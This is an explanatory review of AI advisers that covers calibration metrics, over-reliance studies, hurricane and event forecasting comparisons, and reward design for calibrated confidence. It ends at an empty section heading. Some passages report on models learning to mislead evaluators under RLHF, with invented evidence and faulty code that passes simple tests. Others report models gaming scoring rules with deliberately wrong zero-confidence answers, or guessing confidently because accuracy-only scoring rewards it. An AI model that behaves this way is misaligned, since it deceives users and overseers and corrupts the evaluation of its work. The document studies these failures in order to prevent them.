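# AI advisers that are more accurate than their users: building them, calibrating them and limiting over-reliance

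## What it means for an adviser to be accurate, calibrated and relied upon

An AI adviser is a computer system that recommends an answer or an action to a person, who may accept or reject it. Some advisers do a single task, such as diagnosing a disease from a scan or estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. Others are general chatbots, built on large language models, that people ask about their health, savings or code. The user is the person who receives the advice and, in most settings, makes the decision and is responsible for it.

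An adviser that is more accurate than its users sometimes hardly improves their decisions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a randomised trial in which GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored 92% on written cases by itself. Physicians scored 76% with access to the model and 74% without it. Researchers therefore measure the quality of the advice separately from how people use it.

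### A judge, an adviser and a chance to revise

The judge-adviser system, which Sniezek and Buckley introduced in 1995, is a standard arrangement in psychology for studying advice. One person, the judge, answers a question, sees an adviser's answer, and then gives a final answer, which may differ from the first. In research on AI advice, the user is the judge and the AI system is the adviser.

In a trial from an experiment in *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), for example, a participant read a short profile of a person, predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year, and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. The participant then saw the AI's prediction with a brief explanation, and had to pick out the features mentioned in the explanation to show they had read it. Finally, the participant predicted again and gave a new confidence rating.

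With the first answer on record, the experimenter can see what the advice changed. For yes-or-no questions the usual measure is the switch fraction, the share of cases in which users change their answer after seeing the advice. For numerical estimates it is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses that two cities are 300 km apart, receives the advice "400 km" and settles on 325 km has given the advice a weight of 0.25. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on reliance. In 20, users decided first and revised afterwards. Also, 20 recruited novices, so this literature has mostly measured how lay people treat advice on tasks outside their jobs.

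Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, trained a model to recognise ear disease in photographs taken through an endoscope. Thirteen clinicians diagnosed 100 images alone, then diagnosed the same images three months later in a new order, with the model's diagnosis on the screen. The model by itself was right on 95% of the images. Professors of otology diagnosed 79% of the images correctly alone and 90% with the model. Senior residents improved from 65% to 94%, and junior residents from 54% to 87%.

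Those gains are probably somewhat too large. Every clinician did the unaided reading first, so practice may account for part of the rise. The long interval also added noise, since in 33 readings a clinician dropped a correct diagnosis that the model agreed with. Yi and colleagues also discarded every image on which their two labelling specialists disagreed, which removed hard cases for both the doctors and the model. But it is clear enough that the adviser was much more accurate than its users and that they gained a great deal from it.

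### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

Accuracy is the share of an adviser's answers that are right. Confidence is the probability the adviser assigns to its answer being right. An adviser is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong. Discrimination is how well confidence separates the right answers from the wrong ones.

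An adviser can be perfectly calibrated without its confidence helping users decide which answers to doubt. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) give the example of an adviser that is right 60% of the time and attaches 60% confidence to every answer. For a user with time to check one answer in ten, choosing by the adviser's confidence would be no better than choosing at random.

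Another adviser might be right 95% of the time and state 99% confidence in every answer. Most people would rightly prefer this one. It is still overconfident, and by more than the four-point gap suggests, because a user who believes the stated confidence will see five times as many errors as expected, five in a hundred answers instead of one. Since the confidence is the same for every answer, it also doesn't help the user tell errors from correct answers.

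A third adviser states 90% confidence in half of its answers and 55% in the other half, and is right at those rates. Its overall accuracy is only 72.5%, but its user can tell which answers most need checking. Over 200 answers it makes 55 errors, and 45 of them are among the 100 answers given with 55% confidence.

### Scoring ten answers

Three scores measure these differences. The ear model did not display its confidence, but suppose it had shown 90% for six images, of which it diagnosed five correctly, and 50% for four others, of which it diagnosed two correctly.

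The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (confidence − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between an adviser's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Suppose an adviser gives six answers at 90% confidence, five of them right, and four answers at 50%. Each right answer at 90% adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, the wrong one adds 0.81, and each answer at 50% adds 0.25 whether it is right or wrong. The total is 5 × 0.01 + 0.81 + 4 × 0.25 = 1.86, so the Brier score for the ten answers is 0.186. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that on average it is lowest when the stated confidence is the true probability, so it can also serve as a reward in training.

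*EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the score splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. For these ten answers, uncertainty adds 0.21, which depends only on the adviser being right seven times in ten. Miscalibration adds 0.003. Resolution, which measures how much accuracy differs between the 90% and 50% answers, subtracts 0.027.

Expected calibration error (ECE) looks at calibration alone. It sorts the answers into bands of confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each band by its share of the answers:

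ECE = Σ (answers in band / N) × |accuracy in band − confidence in band|

In the 90% band, five out of six is 83.3%, a gap of 6.7 points. In the 50% band there is no gap. The ECE is therefore 0.6 × 0.067 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.04. Ten answers are far too few for a reliable estimate. Six answers cannot be right exactly 90% of the time, so even a perfectly calibrated adviser would show some error here. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) lists this kind of statistical bias among the weaknesses of ECE, along with its dependence on where the analyst draws the bands.

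AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right answer and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counted as half a win, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For example, seven right and three wrong answers make 21 possible pairs. If the right answer has the higher confidence in 10 pairs, the same confidence in 9 and lower confidence in 2, AUROC is 14.5/21, or 0.69.

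If the model had instead attached 70% to all ten answers, the ECE would have fallen from 0.04 to zero, an apparent improvement, but the Brier score would have risen to 0.21 and AUROC would have dropped to 0.5. Choosing by ECE would therefore favour the version whose confidence gives the user no information about any particular image. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports AUROC alongside ECE for this reason. AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked, so it doesn't detect when the confidence levels themselves are wrong. If the 90% and 50% were replaced with 99% and 95%, AUROC would stay at 0.69 while the ECE would jump to 0.27.

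Here are the same scores for the three invented advisers, over a long run of answers.

| Confidence given | Answers right | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every answer | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 99% on every answer | 95% | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 90% on half, 55% on half | 90% and 55% | 0 | 0.17 | 0.72 |

The overconfident adviser has by far the best Brier score because it is rarely wrong, and its uninformative confidence hardly worsens the score. Brier scores are useful for comparing two versions of an adviser with the same accuracy, but they don't reliably show which of two unequally accurate advisers has the more trustworthy confidence.

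Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard AUROC, a measure of discrimination, as less interpretable than calibration and less useful once a system is in use, while Yona and colleagues recommend putting discrimination first. Which matters more depends on the decision the user has to make. Weighing a treatment's risk against the chance that the diagnosis is right requires calibration, because the stated probability has to match how often such diagnoses are correct. Users need discrimination when they are deciding which of forty answers to check, and the risk of over-reliance depends mostly on this kind of decision.

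Discrimination is also where language models have had the most room to improve. In the published tests that Yona and colleagues reviewed, AUROC on factual questions mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting that rate to 5% by withholding the least confident answers also withheld 52% of the correct ones. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it became negligible only at 0.95 or above. The tests covered models such as GPT-4, so current systems may do better, but any adviser with an AUROC near 0.7 can flag most of its errors only by also flagging many correct answers.

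### Following advice too much or too little

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures reliance only over the cases in which the user's own answer differs from the adviser's, because when the answers match, we can't tell whether the user followed the adviser. In the ear study, the clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the model's in 499 of 1,300 readings, and they switched to the model's diagnosis in 395 of those (79%).

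Over-reliance means following advice when the information available to the user gave better reason to reject it, and under-reliance means rejecting advice when that information gave better reason to follow it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reports that Parasuraman and Riley called these failures misuse and disuse in 1997. Many experiments more crudely count any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance and any rejection of right advice as under-reliance, although a user may have had good reason to accept advice that turned out wrong. Some even count it as over-reliance when the user and adviser independently made the same mistake, so the advice changed nothing.

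Still, by the crude count, the clinicians in the ear study made more errors by rejecting good advice than by following bad advice. They switched to a wrong diagnosis from the model 16 times. They kept their own diagnosis in 104 readings where the model disagreed, and the model was right in at least 55 of those. (It misread five images, which gives 65 readings across thirteen clinicians. Sixteen of those were switches, so the model was wrong in at most 49 of the 104.)

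Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. Psychologists first described it in aviation, among crews who trusted a cockpit display over their other instruments. Automation bias can cause over-reliance, but so can haste or ignorance of the subject.

Algorithm aversion, a term Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced in 2015, is the tendency to rely less on an algorithm than on a person even when the algorithm performs better. Not every user who neglects an AI's advice is averse to algorithms. In the pension experiment of *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), most participants moved their portfolios in the direction the AI recommended but kept considerable weight on their first choice, much as people do with advice from humans.

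### Errors the user cannot see

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a model of advice-taking to show that when the adviser is more accurate than the user, accepting more of its advice improves results on average. If the ear clinicians had always deferred to the AI, they would all have scored 95%, higher than any of the three groups, but they would also have repeated all five of its errors.

To catch those errors and keep the gains, a user needs some sign of which answers are wrong. Disagreement, the most obvious sign, is unreliable when the adviser is much more accurate than the user, because the adviser is usually right. In the ear study, the model was right in at least 434 of the 499 disagreements. A clinician who investigated each one would have found more than six of their own mistakes for every mistake by the model, and would have missed the cases where both made the same mistake. Yona and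 colleagues expect the difficulty to grow, because more sophisticated output is harder for users to verify.

Users sometimes know things that the adviser does not. A doctor in a clinic can ask how long a patient's ear has hurt, but the clinicians in the study had only the same still image as the model. When users have no extra information, the adviser's confidence may be their only guide to whether to rely on its advice.

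Chatbot users usually have to infer a model's confidence from its text, using a stated percentage, a hedge or the tone. The model computes a probability for each word it produces, but users usually don't see those probabilities. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers from models of the time, including GPT-3.5, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate.

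Developers publish little that helps users judge how far to trust an adviser's stated confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The documents for all nine gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reported calibration. OpenAI's GPT-4 report had included it, but later releases did not.

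## Making the adviser more accurate than its users

The ear model outscored professors of otology, even though specialists had supplied the diagnoses that counted as correct. Whether a system that learns from experts can outperform them depends a lot on its training target, which is what the developer trains it to predict.

### Outcomes or human judgements

A developer building an adviser for skin cancer could label each photograph with a biopsy result or a dermatologist's opinion. The biopsy result is an outcome label, because it records what the lesion turned out to be, and the opinion is a human label. A model trained on outcome labels can pick up signs that no dermatologist knows to look for, and it doesn't learn the mistakes that dermatologists share. Human labels are cheaper and faster to collect, and they are the only option for some tasks, such as judging whether an essay is well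 argued, where no later event shows the right answer.

The choice of which outcomes to train on also matters. Many AI weather models learn from gridded reconstructions of past weather. The grid squares are about 28 km wide, which is too coarse to capture a hurricane's strongest winds, so a model that reproduced the grid perfectly would still underestimate the storm's strength. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, therefore also trained Google DeepMind's model on the recorded position, wind speed, pressure and size of past storms. The records covered nearly 5,000 storms, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026). Intensity forecasts were systematically better when they came from the outputs trained on these records instead of from the grid, but forecasts of a storm's path improved only slightly.

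Storm records involve human judgement. After each season, specialists at the US National Hurricane Center reconstruct every storm's "best track" and deliberately smooth out short wobbles. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) note in *Forecast Verification Report* that the smoothed position can be 5 to 10 miles from where the storm's eye was at a given hour. But the specialists draw the track with hindsight, so a model trained on it doesn't learn to repeat the errors in their forecasts.

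### Why imitating people need not cap a model at their level

Suppose nine doctors judge the same yes-or-no case. Each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least five of them are:

P(majority right) = Σ (k = 5 to 9) C(9, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(9−k) ≈ 0.90

Here C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the nine are right. Together, nine mediocre judges are as accurate as one good judge, because their mistakes tend to cancel.

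A model trained to imitate doctors can get the benefit of a majority vote, even if only one doctor labels each case. Over many cases, it learns how often doctors give each answer for a given kind of case. If 70% of the labels for a certain pattern correctly say cancer, a model that always gives the most common answer will be right about that pattern every time, while the doctors are wrong about it 30% of the time.

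In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues showed that a chess model can play better than the people whose games it was trained on. They trained a model only on games between players rated up to 1,000, who are weak amateurs. When the model played the moves it considered most likely, its rating was about 1,500. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, which the researchers attributed to too little variety in its training games.

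Shared errors shrink the gain from combining judgments. Suppose that on one case in five all the doctors make the same mistake, and that on the other cases each is right 87.5% of the time, independently. Each doctor is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority of nine is now right only about 80% of the time, and a thousand doctors would do no better. A model that imitated them would repeat the shared mistakes, probably with high confidence, since the doctors who labelled those cases all agreed.

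An adviser can also be more accurate than its users by doing more work on each case. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take a human forecaster a week. De Neufville works with Preseen, an AI company whose system read official results published in Amharic to answer one question about an Ethiopian election.

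### Rewarding answers that people approve of

Chatbots learn partly from another kind of human label. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. The developer then trains the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. This rewards answers that look right to the evaluator, whether or not they are right.

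For example, suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and evaluators approve 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 70%. If the model makes its wrong answers more convincing, so that evaluators approve 60% of them, its approval rate rises to 78% while its accuracy stays at 60%. Without making its wrong answers more convincing, the model would have to raise its accuracy to 76% to reach the same approval rate, and training will favour whichever change is easier.

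In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about a long text, or the programs it had written. After RLHF, people approved more of the model's work, but it was no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 on the programming task. On the reading task, the model had learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers. On the programming task, it produced faulty code that passed the simple tests people tended to run.

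Those models were small and are now old, so the figures are weak evidence of the size of the effect in current chatbots. The incentive remains wherever developers reward approval and evaluators can't check the answer. It is especially dangerous in an adviser that is more accurate than its users, because evaluators who are only as skilled as the users often can't tell a persuasive error from a correct answer. When results can be checked, developers can avoid the problem by rewarding programs that pass hidden tests or forecasts that match what happened. They can reward well-calibrated confidence similarly, as the next section explains.

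### What a fair comparison requires

To show that an adviser is more accurate than its users, a developer should test both on the same cases, because a difference in accuracy could otherwise be due to one side having easier cases.

A fair comparison also gives the adviser and its users the information they would have in practice, and nothing from later. This is hard to guarantee when researchers test a language model on questions that are already settled, because the answer may be in its training data or search results. Several papers have used such tests to claim that language models beat the best human forecasters, and *AI forecasting in 2026* treats those claims as inconclusive for this reason.

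The answers used to score accuracy must also be reliable. In the ear study, a clinician who correctly disagreed with both labelling specialists would have lost a point, and a model trained on similar opinions would have gained one for repeating their mistake.

Finally, the people an adviser is tested against should resemble its intended users. Beating students doesn't show that an adviser would beat consultants, and an adviser that only ties with the world's best specialists may be far more accurate than its typical user.

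Forecasting hurricanes and world events meets these conditions better than most fields do, including medicine, because a storm takes a definite path and an election has a winner, regardless of what anyone predicted. A later section covers the trials comparing doctors with AI.

### Hurricane forecasts

Google DeepMind's model takes two recent states of the global atmosphere and predicts the next one, six hours ahead. It repeats this step to forecast up to 15 days ahead. Feeding in different random numbers produces different scenarios, 50 at a time in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026. Averaging a storm's position across the scenarios gives a single track, and some of the errors cancel, as they do among the nine doctors.

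On storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Alet and colleagues counted a forecast only if every model had predicted the same storm from the same starting time. They also treated the main European physics-based system as if its forecasts reached users after 6 hours instead of the usual 12, which favoured that system.

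That result compares the model with other models. For a comparison with people, the Hurricane Center scores its specialists' official forecasts against the best tracks, alongside the models available to them. It adjusts for how hard the storms were by calculating skill:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline is a simple formula that predicts a storm's track from its current motion and the behaviour of past storms. If the baseline misses by 200 km and a forecaster misses by 56 km, the forecaster's skill is 72%. The specialists achieved that level of skill for Atlantic tracks two days ahead in 2025.

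DeepMind's model predicted Atlantic storm tracks slightly more accurately than the specialists that year at 12 to 72 hours ahead. In the eastern Pacific, it beat them at 48 to 120 hours, even though the specialists set accuracy records. Cangialosi and colleagues found that the specialists predicted the intensity of Atlantic storms better at 12 and 96 hours, and that the two were about equal at other lead times. The comparison leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific because the model became available partway through the season.

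The gap in track forecasts widened in 2026. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, up to September 6, the model's errors five days ahead were as much as 30% smaller than the specialists' across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. The two were still about equally accurate on intensity. A month later, Hurricane Isaias struck the Florida Panhandle, where the model had placed its landfall from the start. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models had first forecast a track towards Louisiana. One storm is weak evidence, but the model has now beaten the official track forecasts at most ranges in two successive seasons, which is hard to attribute to luck.

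These comparisons are between the model and specialists who could see its forecasts and used them, so the official forecasts already contain some of its advice. An unaided specialist would probably do worse. In forecasting track, the adviser alone has been more accurate than the users who had access to it.

Part of the reason is that the specialists want steady forecasts as well as accurate ones. Models can swing between runs six hours apart, and officials can't order an evacuation, cancel it and order it again. Lowry explains that the centre knowingly gives up some accuracy for steadier forecasts. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had by far the smallest track errors, but at first its forecasts shifted much more than the official ones.

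The specialists also have information that the model doesn't use. Dan Brown, who heads the centre's operations, says in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that they examine live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure. From 2023 to 2025 they caught more cases of rapid strengthening than the models did, although DeepMind's model was available for only part of the last season. The evidence strongly favours the model for predicting a storm's track, but doesn't yet show that it predicts intensity better than the specialists do.

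### Forecasts of world events

Superforecasters are people with outstanding records of predicting events such as elections and central bank decisions. ForecastBench, an ongoing test of language models, uses them as its human standard. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports July 2026 results in which several AI systems were statistically level with the median superforecast. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into parts, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several language models.

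The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* compares models and superforecasters that did not answer the same questions at the same time. The institute last collected superforecasts in 2024, and by the time of publication the newest models had no questions in common with the original human sample. The institute therefore compares Brier scores after adjusting for the estimated difficulty of each group's questions. It acknowledges that this method becomes less reliable with time.

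Good Judgment also objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and seldom updated their answers, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise as news arrives. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. The comparison is also biased in the other direction. As a reader commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, the human score comes from the median of a crowd, which usually beats most of the crowd's members.

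Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and the AI systems may see the market price. According to Good Judgment, the forecasts of GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. An adviser that copied the price would look accurate but give its user no information beyond the price itself. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested every ForecastBench entrant with enough settled market questions. By August 11, 442 had scored worse than the price they were given, and none had beaten it after a correction for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median hadn't beaten it either.

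Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a cleaner comparison, with new human forecasts each time. For its *FutureEval Spring Results*, ten professional forecasters and a team of ten bots answered the same 99 questions in early 2026. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It also chose the bots by their results on other questions, so that none would be selected for lucky answers on the test. The professionals had three days per question and could discuss it. The bots answered in the final 90 minutes, which gave them slightly more recent news.

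For an event that happens, the head-to-head score is:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

If the professionals gave the event 60% and the bots gave it 49%, the bots score about −20, which was their average in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that their average was −1.25 in spring 2026 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37) and −0.26 in the summer. The summer difference is far too small to distinguish from chance, though the professionals could still have a modest true lead. Four of the ten professionals each outscored every bot.

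A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the top ten. Adding members to a team helps when they are about as good as the rest and make different mistakes. A large field of bots includes many weak ones, and bots built on the same few language models are likely to share errors.

AI forecasters have about caught up with the best human forecasters but haven't clearly passed them. In the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and bots, bots held five of the top ten places on August 20, 2026. De Neufville cautions that such tournaments are more like exhibitions than strict tests. Even so, most users of a forecasting adviser are much less accurate than the best forecasters, so a leading system would very likely be more accurate than almost anyone who asked it for advice.

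### When outcomes exist only for the cases people chose

In many fields, people's decisions determine which outcomes can be seen. A bank learns whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it lends the money. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this *The Selective Labels Problem* in 2017, and it affects both the training and the testing of an adviser.

Suppose 1,000 applicants look identical in a bank's records. Loan officers interview them all and lend to the 200 who seem most reliable, of whom 180 repay. Of the 800 they refuse, 480 would have repaid, but the bank never finds out. A model trained on the loans will predict that applicants with this record repay 90% of the time, when the true figure for all 1,000 is 66%. If the bank then drops the interviews and lends to everyone the model rates at 90%, 34% of the borrowers will default instead of 10%. A test on past loans would not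 reveal this error, because 90% of those borrowers did repay.

Assuming that every refused applicant would have defaulted fills the gaps, but it turns the officers' opinions into labels, so the model learns the officers' mistakes as if they were outcomes.

Medical testing has the same problem, since a test result exists only for patients whom a doctor chose to test. In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), Mullainathan and Obermeyer studied emergency patients who might have been having a heart attack. They checked whether untested patients had heart attacks or died in the following weeks. Doctors had tested many low-risk patients and left many high-risk patients untested. Later events are an imperfect substitute for test results, but without them the comparison would have left out the untested patients.

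The most direct remedy is to approve or test a small random sample of the cases that people would have turned away. This costs money, and in some fields it would be unethical. Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a cheaper method that relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. Suppose a bank assigns applicants to loan officers at random, and the most lenient officer approves 90% while a stricter one approves 70%. The analyst starts with the lenient officer's approvals and has the model reject the riskiest until only 70% of that officer's applicants remain approved. The bank knows whether each of these borrowers repaid, so the analyst can compare their default rate with that of the strict officer's borrowers. The method gives no information about the 10% whom even the lenient officer refused.

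## Training the adviser to state how likely it is to be right

When developers can check a language model's answers, they usually train it by giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then adjusting the model to make rewarded answers more likely. This method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, has made models much better at mathematics and programming. It also tends to make them overconfident, because the reward doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence.

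### Why rewarding only right answers encourages guessing

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, and a model has a 10% chance of guessing a date correctly. If it guesses, it scores 0.1 points on average, and if it answers "I don't know", it scores nothing. Guessing has the higher average score however small the chance of being right, and the model scores the same whether or not it admits that it is guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks create the same incentive when they rank models by accuracy. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives an example of the result. When researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Kalai's PhD dissertation, it confidently gave three different titles, all wrong.

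Training also raises the probability that a model assigns to its own answers. A model can get the full reward on a question by always giving one response that works, so training tends to concentrate probability on a single response. This concentration carries over to new questions, including those the model gets wrong. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect while training Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on mathematics. Its average confidence on a set of competition problems rose from 0.88 to above 0.98, but by the end of training it solved only about 42% of them.

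### A reward for both the answer and the confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for stating the wrong confidence. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons about a question, gives an answer y, writes a short analysis of what might be wrong with it, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. A program then compares y with the known answer and sets correctness to 1 or 0. The reward is:

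reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²

The penalty is the Brier score for a single answer. To see what it encourages, take an answer with a 0.7 chance of being right. If the model states 0.7, it earns 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 when the answer is right and −0.7² = −0.49 when it is wrong. On average it earns:

0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × (−0.49) = 0.49

If the model states 1 instead, it earns 1 when right and −1 when wrong, an average of only 0.40. Understating confidence costs something too, since stating 0.5 earns 0.45. For an answer whose chance of being right is p, the general formula is:

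average reward = p² − (q − p)²

The model loses nothing to the second term only if it states the true probability. Its reward is then p², so an answer that is more likely to be right earns a higher reward. A model choosing between an answer with a 0.7 chance of being right and one with a 0.4 chance can earn up to 0.49 from the first but only up to 0.16 from the second. Damani and colleagues prove that the reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states that answer's true chance of being right.

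The reward must include the point for a right answer. Without it, an answer with probability p of being right earns at best −p(1 − p) on average, which is −0.21 when p is 0.7 and zero when the answer is certain to be wrong. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier penalty alone, its accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which were useless even though its confidence was perfectly calibrated.

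### How some scores reward deliberate mistakes

Other proper scoring rules can fail even with the extra point. The log score adds ln q to the reward when the answer is right and ln(1 − q) when it is wrong. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated as 50%, then earns on average:

0.5 × (1 + ln 0.5) + 0.5 × ln 0.5 ≈ −0.19

A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns ln 1 = 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) calculate in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that this is more than the model's best answer earns on average when its chance of being right is below about 65%. Doubling the Brier penalty creates the same problem below 50%.

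Damani and colleagues give a condition that rules this out. At every stated confidence q, the bonus for a right answer must be at least as large as the scoring rule's penalty for a right answer minus its penalty for a wrong one. With the Brier score, that difference is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q, which is never more than 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough. With the log score, the difference grows without limit as q approaches zero, so no fixed bonus is enough.

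To test this, Damani and colleagues invented a task in which a model was given up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next draw. The model trained with the log score gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. The model trained with the Brier score kept making real predictions and was right 34% of the time, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02. But on real questions, the log-score model didn't fall back on invalid answers and was only slightly less accurate than the Brier-score model.

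Tan and colleagues did find the problem on real questions, using a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B. On one question-answering dataset, the log score cut accuracy from 63% to 20% on easy questions and from 21% to 2% on hard ones. The doubled Brier penalty cut the original figures to 53% and 10%. Both penalties reduced accuracy proportionally more on the hard questions, where the model had the least to gain from trying. Reducing the log penalty to about a fifth of its size restored normal accuracy. Tan and colleagues also suggest keeping stated confidence between about 0.5% and 99.5% so that the penalty can't become extreme.

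The training algorithm can also distort a model's confidence, even when the reward is good. GRPO, a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, samples a group of responses to each question and compares each response's reward with the group average. It then divides the differences by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a model is predicting an event that happens 70% of the time, and samples confidences of 0.7 and 0.8. Under the Brier penalty, 0.8 earns 0.05 more when the event happens and 0.15 less when it doesn't, so 0.7 is better on average. After the division, the small gain counts as much as the large loss. Since 0.8 earns more seven times in ten, training pushes the confidence up.

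Bereket and Leskovec (*Uncalibrated Reasoning*, 2025) tested GRPO on simulated data with known probabilities. Standard GRPO, which divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group, drove predictions to the highest or lowest value available, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.24. Without the division, ECE was below 0.01. Damani and colleagues left the division out of their training.

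Some advisers don't need reinforcement learning. If the developer knows the right diagnosis for every training photograph, as with the ear model, the model can assign a probability to each possible disease and learn directly from a proper scoring rule. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that this reaches the same optimum as reinforcement learning without the random noise of sampling answers. The log score is safe here because it depends on the probability given to the true disease, so the model can't choose an easier answer to be graded on. Reinforcement learning is the right tool when the developer sees only the result of the action taken. For example, the developer may learn that a message went to the wrong department but not which department would have been right.

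### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question requires the model to combine facts from two paragraphs, which appear among several irrelevant ones. They removed one or both of the useful paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer with too little information. They trained a second copy with the ordinary reward for comparison.

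On HotpotQA, the ordinary copy had an ECE of 0.37 and the RLCR copy had an ECE of 0.03. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0% and 62.1%. The ordinary copy's AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, and the RLCR copy's was 0.69. In a separate run on mathematics, RLCR reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, again with almost no change in accuracy.

The new reward produced most of the improvement, and the written analysis added a little. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09, but its responses were less than half as long. A developer who needs short responses could therefore skip the analysis and keep most of the improvement.

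RLCR did much worse on questions unlike those it had trained on. Its ECE averaged 0.21 across six other datasets, which is still a large error, though far lower than the ordinary copy's 0.46 and the untrained model's 0.40. Its confidence was also inconsistent. When the researchers sampled several answers to an unfamiliar question, only one of which could be right, the model's confidence in them often added up to more than 100%. For a general adviser, results on unfamiliar questions matter more than results on familiar ones, since users will ask about many things the developer didn't train it on.

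Testing on a single dataset can make a model look better calibrated than it is. The ordinary copy stated 85% to 100% confidence on every dataset, so it looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, where it happened to be right about 90% of the time.

### What small models can show about frontier systems

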